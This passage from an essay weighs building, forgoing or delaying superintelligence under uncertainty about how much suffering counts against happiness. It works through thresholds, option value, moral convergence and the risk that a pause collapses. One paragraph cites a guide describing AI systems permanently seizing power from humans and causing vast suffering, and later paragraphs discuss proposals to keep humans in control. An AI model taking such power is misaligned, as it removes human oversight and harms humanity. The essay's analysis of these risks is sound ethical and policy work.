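| 80% | Build now | 23% |
| 90% | Build now, narrowly | 10% |
| 95% | Forgo | 57% |
| 99% | Forgo | 92% |

Waiting helps most at a credence of about 90 percent, where the two permanent choices are almost equally good and a discovery in either direction would be very valuable. Below about 48 percent, waiting is never better than building now, even if people were certain to obey. If the theories were instead matched to agree on the value of happiness, Ben would need *p* above 99.9 percent at a credence of 95 percent, because even a small risk of disobedience would outweigh any possible gain according to classical utilitarianism.

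Two people with the same credence can also differ in how much they expect to learn. Rozendal compares this to drawing balls from an urn, putting each one back, and guessing how many are blue. A person might make the same guess after three draws as after thirty, but three more draws could easily change the first guess and would hardly affect the second. Most people have thought about population ethics for a few hours at most, so their credences probably resemble the first guess. New arguments are therefore valuable to them, but looking for such arguments is less valuable because the search may fail.

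### Who would make the later decision

Gloor thinks people give option value far too much weight. Some have argued that even a 1 percent credence in an upside-focused view makes preventing extinction a top priority, because later generations could change course if they came to accept a suffering-focused view. He replies that if wise and compassionate people are in charge and willing to change course, humanity will already have avoided most of the worst futures. Most of the suffering he expects would come from futures where events pass a point of no return and such people never gain control, so the option to stop would not be available.

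Given Gloor's reply, Ben has to ask how much of the expected suffering obedience would prevent, not just whether people are at least 57 percent likely to obey. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that careful people will be in charge after the delay and obey whatever the inquiry finds, and a 30 percent chance that careless people will be in charge and build regardless. The chance of obedience seems high enough. But suppose that building would add only 1 unit of suffering if careful people did it and 31 units if careless people did. The expected suffering is still 10 units, but obedience would prevent only 0.7 of them. Waiting is then worth about −4.8, hardly better than building now and much worse than a permanent ban that holds.

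This is a strong objection to waiting, but careless people might also ignore a permanent ban. With these numbers, waiting is again the better choice if they would break the ban in more than about 60 percent of the futures where they are in charge. Supporters of relinquishment need a reason to think a ban adopted now would restrain people who would ignore a moral discovery. It might, if it dismantled the data centers and research teams that a temporary pause would keep ready.

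DiGiovanni makes a similar point in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide to s-risks, describing two ways humanity could survive and still lose the option. People might settle space before reflecting enough, and the distances between their civilizations would then make it hard to coordinate on preventing suffering. Or AI systems might permanently take power from humans and cause s-risks themselves. These are good reasons to doubt that survival alone keeps the option open. They count less against delaying superintelligence, because both dangers become much more likely once somebody has built it. A delay would keep the option open while it lasted, and the danger would come when it ended.

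Rozendal argues that option value requires later generations to be both able and motivated to change humanity's course if the future looks bad. Such people would probably create a good future anyway, so they would rarely need the option to stop. Rozendal concludes that the option value of preventing extinction is not clearly large, or even positive, since any choice we leave open is also open to people who would make it badly. A small group could end humanity when its prospects were excellent. Similarly, a small group could build superintelligence even if further study of ethics favored forgoing it to prevent suffering, or block it even if that study favored building it.

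Gloor does grant that option value counts for something, and he gives three reasons:

- Even after long and careful reflection, there would still be some risk of terrible outcomes for people to reduce.
- Later generations will know more about the world. They might discover, for example, that humanity is more likely to fail to prevent vast suffering elsewhere than to cause it, which would be a reason for suffering-focused people to want superintelligence.
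- If many people come to hold upside-focused views after reflection, the future will probably be better by the standards of those views than it looks today, since those people would try to make it so.

The third reason could matter a lot to Ben. If reflection doubled the value of building in cases where classical utilitarianism turned out to be right, from 81 to 162, the threshold for *p* would fall from 57 to 14 percent. Gloor thinks that option value becomes highly relevant once a person's credence in upside-focused views is reasonably large, but that a small credence isn't enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

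### Whether people would find the answer

The example assumes that the inquiry always identifies the right theory. Suppose instead that people always act on its conclusion, but the conclusion is sometimes wrong. At a credence of 95 percent, Ben should then prefer waiting to forgoing only if the inquiry would be right more than about 70 percent of the time.

The record of population ethics isn't encouraging. As Rozendal notes, every known theory has implications that many ethicists find unacceptable, and philosophers have proved that no theory can satisfy all the principles they find attractive. Some of the disagreement may be about facts, and better evidence could resolve that part. But some may be what Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls fundamental, meaning that it would persist among rational, open-minded people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts.

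Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to expect such disagreement to last. People agree today on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. As technology lets people pursue what they ultimately care about, their goals could move far apart. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 meters, but far apart after 100 miles. Humanity has done so little moral reflection that people may agree now only because their views have not yet had time to diverge.

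Forethought also considers whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, the correct view could seem so alien that people would refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there aren't, people who begin with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Ben could still find out what he would believe after more thought, but he couldn't assume that others would agree.

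These arguments are persuasive about Forethought's question of whether most people will agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future. But Ben only has to learn whether suffering counts for more or less than R times as much as happiness. People could agree on that while disagreeing about which pleasures are best or what else makes life worth living. A good argument that the weight is at most 5, or that happiness can't compensate for torture, would be enough for many decisions.

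The inquiry could also be biased. If values that favor more life tend to win out, as DiGiovanni expects, a conclusion in favor of building would be weaker evidence than it seemed, and Ben should plan in advance to give it less weight. The bias could also run the other way, because people who have spent generations under a ban could have grown attached to it.

Superintelligence might be the best tool for moral inquiry. It could let each person explore what they would think after millions of years of reflection from many starting points. Ben can't use superintelligence to decide whether to build it, so he would have to rely on human philosophers and weaker AI systems. Forethought doubts that superintelligent advice would produce agreement, since many people would ignore a conclusion they disliked or, like politicians today, choose advisers who already shared their outlook.

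### Whether a delay would hold, and whether it would end

A delay can fail by collapsing early or by becoming permanent. Which failure should worry Ben depends on what he would choose without it.

At 95 percent credence in the weighted view, Ben would forgo superintelligence if he couldn't delay the decision. A permanent delay would give him the same result, so this possibility doesn't affect the 57 percent threshold. A collapse of the delay is much worse, because somebody would build superintelligence before people had learned anything. Even if people would certainly obey the eventual finding, Ben should prefer a permanent ban that holds if the delay has more than about a 45 percent chance of collapsing. At 80 percent credence, he would build now if he couldn't delay, and the danger is that the delay never ends. A 38 percent chance of this is enough to make building now better, even if people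 would certainly obey the finding.

Competition creates a serious risk that a delay would collapse. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development everywhere at once. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The tools would make a delay possible without committing anyone to it, so people who disagree about superintelligence could still agree to develop them.

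wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, worries about the opposite failure. Rapid AI progress depends on enormous investment, and a pause would destroy the momentum that keeps investors paying. Restarting would be difficult, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress, and humanity might never build superintelligence. The point about momentum is plausible, but it supports a long delay better than a permanent one. wolajacy accepts that computer chips would keep improving, and cheaper chips would make a later attempt easier to fund.

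Some proposals call for a much longer wait than any pause now under discussion. Ord and MacAskill have promoted a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then works out what a good future would be. *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) collects suggested lengths ranging from centuries to perhaps a million years, and calls the plan "spectacularly bad". *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of waiting. A ban on superintelligence alone would restrict much less, so the objection applies only weakly to it.

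The wiki entry *Long reflection* describes another criticism, which is harder to avoid. Making humanity safe enough to reflect would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global governance, which are the decisions people were supposed to postpone. A worldwide delay might also require an authority strong enough to inspect every large data center. If that authority proved hard to remove, delaying the choice about superintelligence would rule out some other choices.

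MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as a society that is on track for a nearly ideal future without yet knowing what that future looks like. Such a society might keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. This partly answers Gloor, because using a delay to build such institutions would raise the chance that careful people are in charge when it ends. The essay doesn't settle whether to slow AI down for this purpose.

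The companies' own proposals aim instead to keep humans in control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future, but that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

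Limits like these would give Ben some time, and humans must keep control if they are to act on what they learn about ethics. But the conditions for moving ahead concern safety and human abilities, and engineers could meet them while philosophers still disagreed about suffering. If Ben wants the delay to be used for learning about ethics, he would have to ask for a further condition, such as a public decision on whether the remaining risk of suffering is acceptable.
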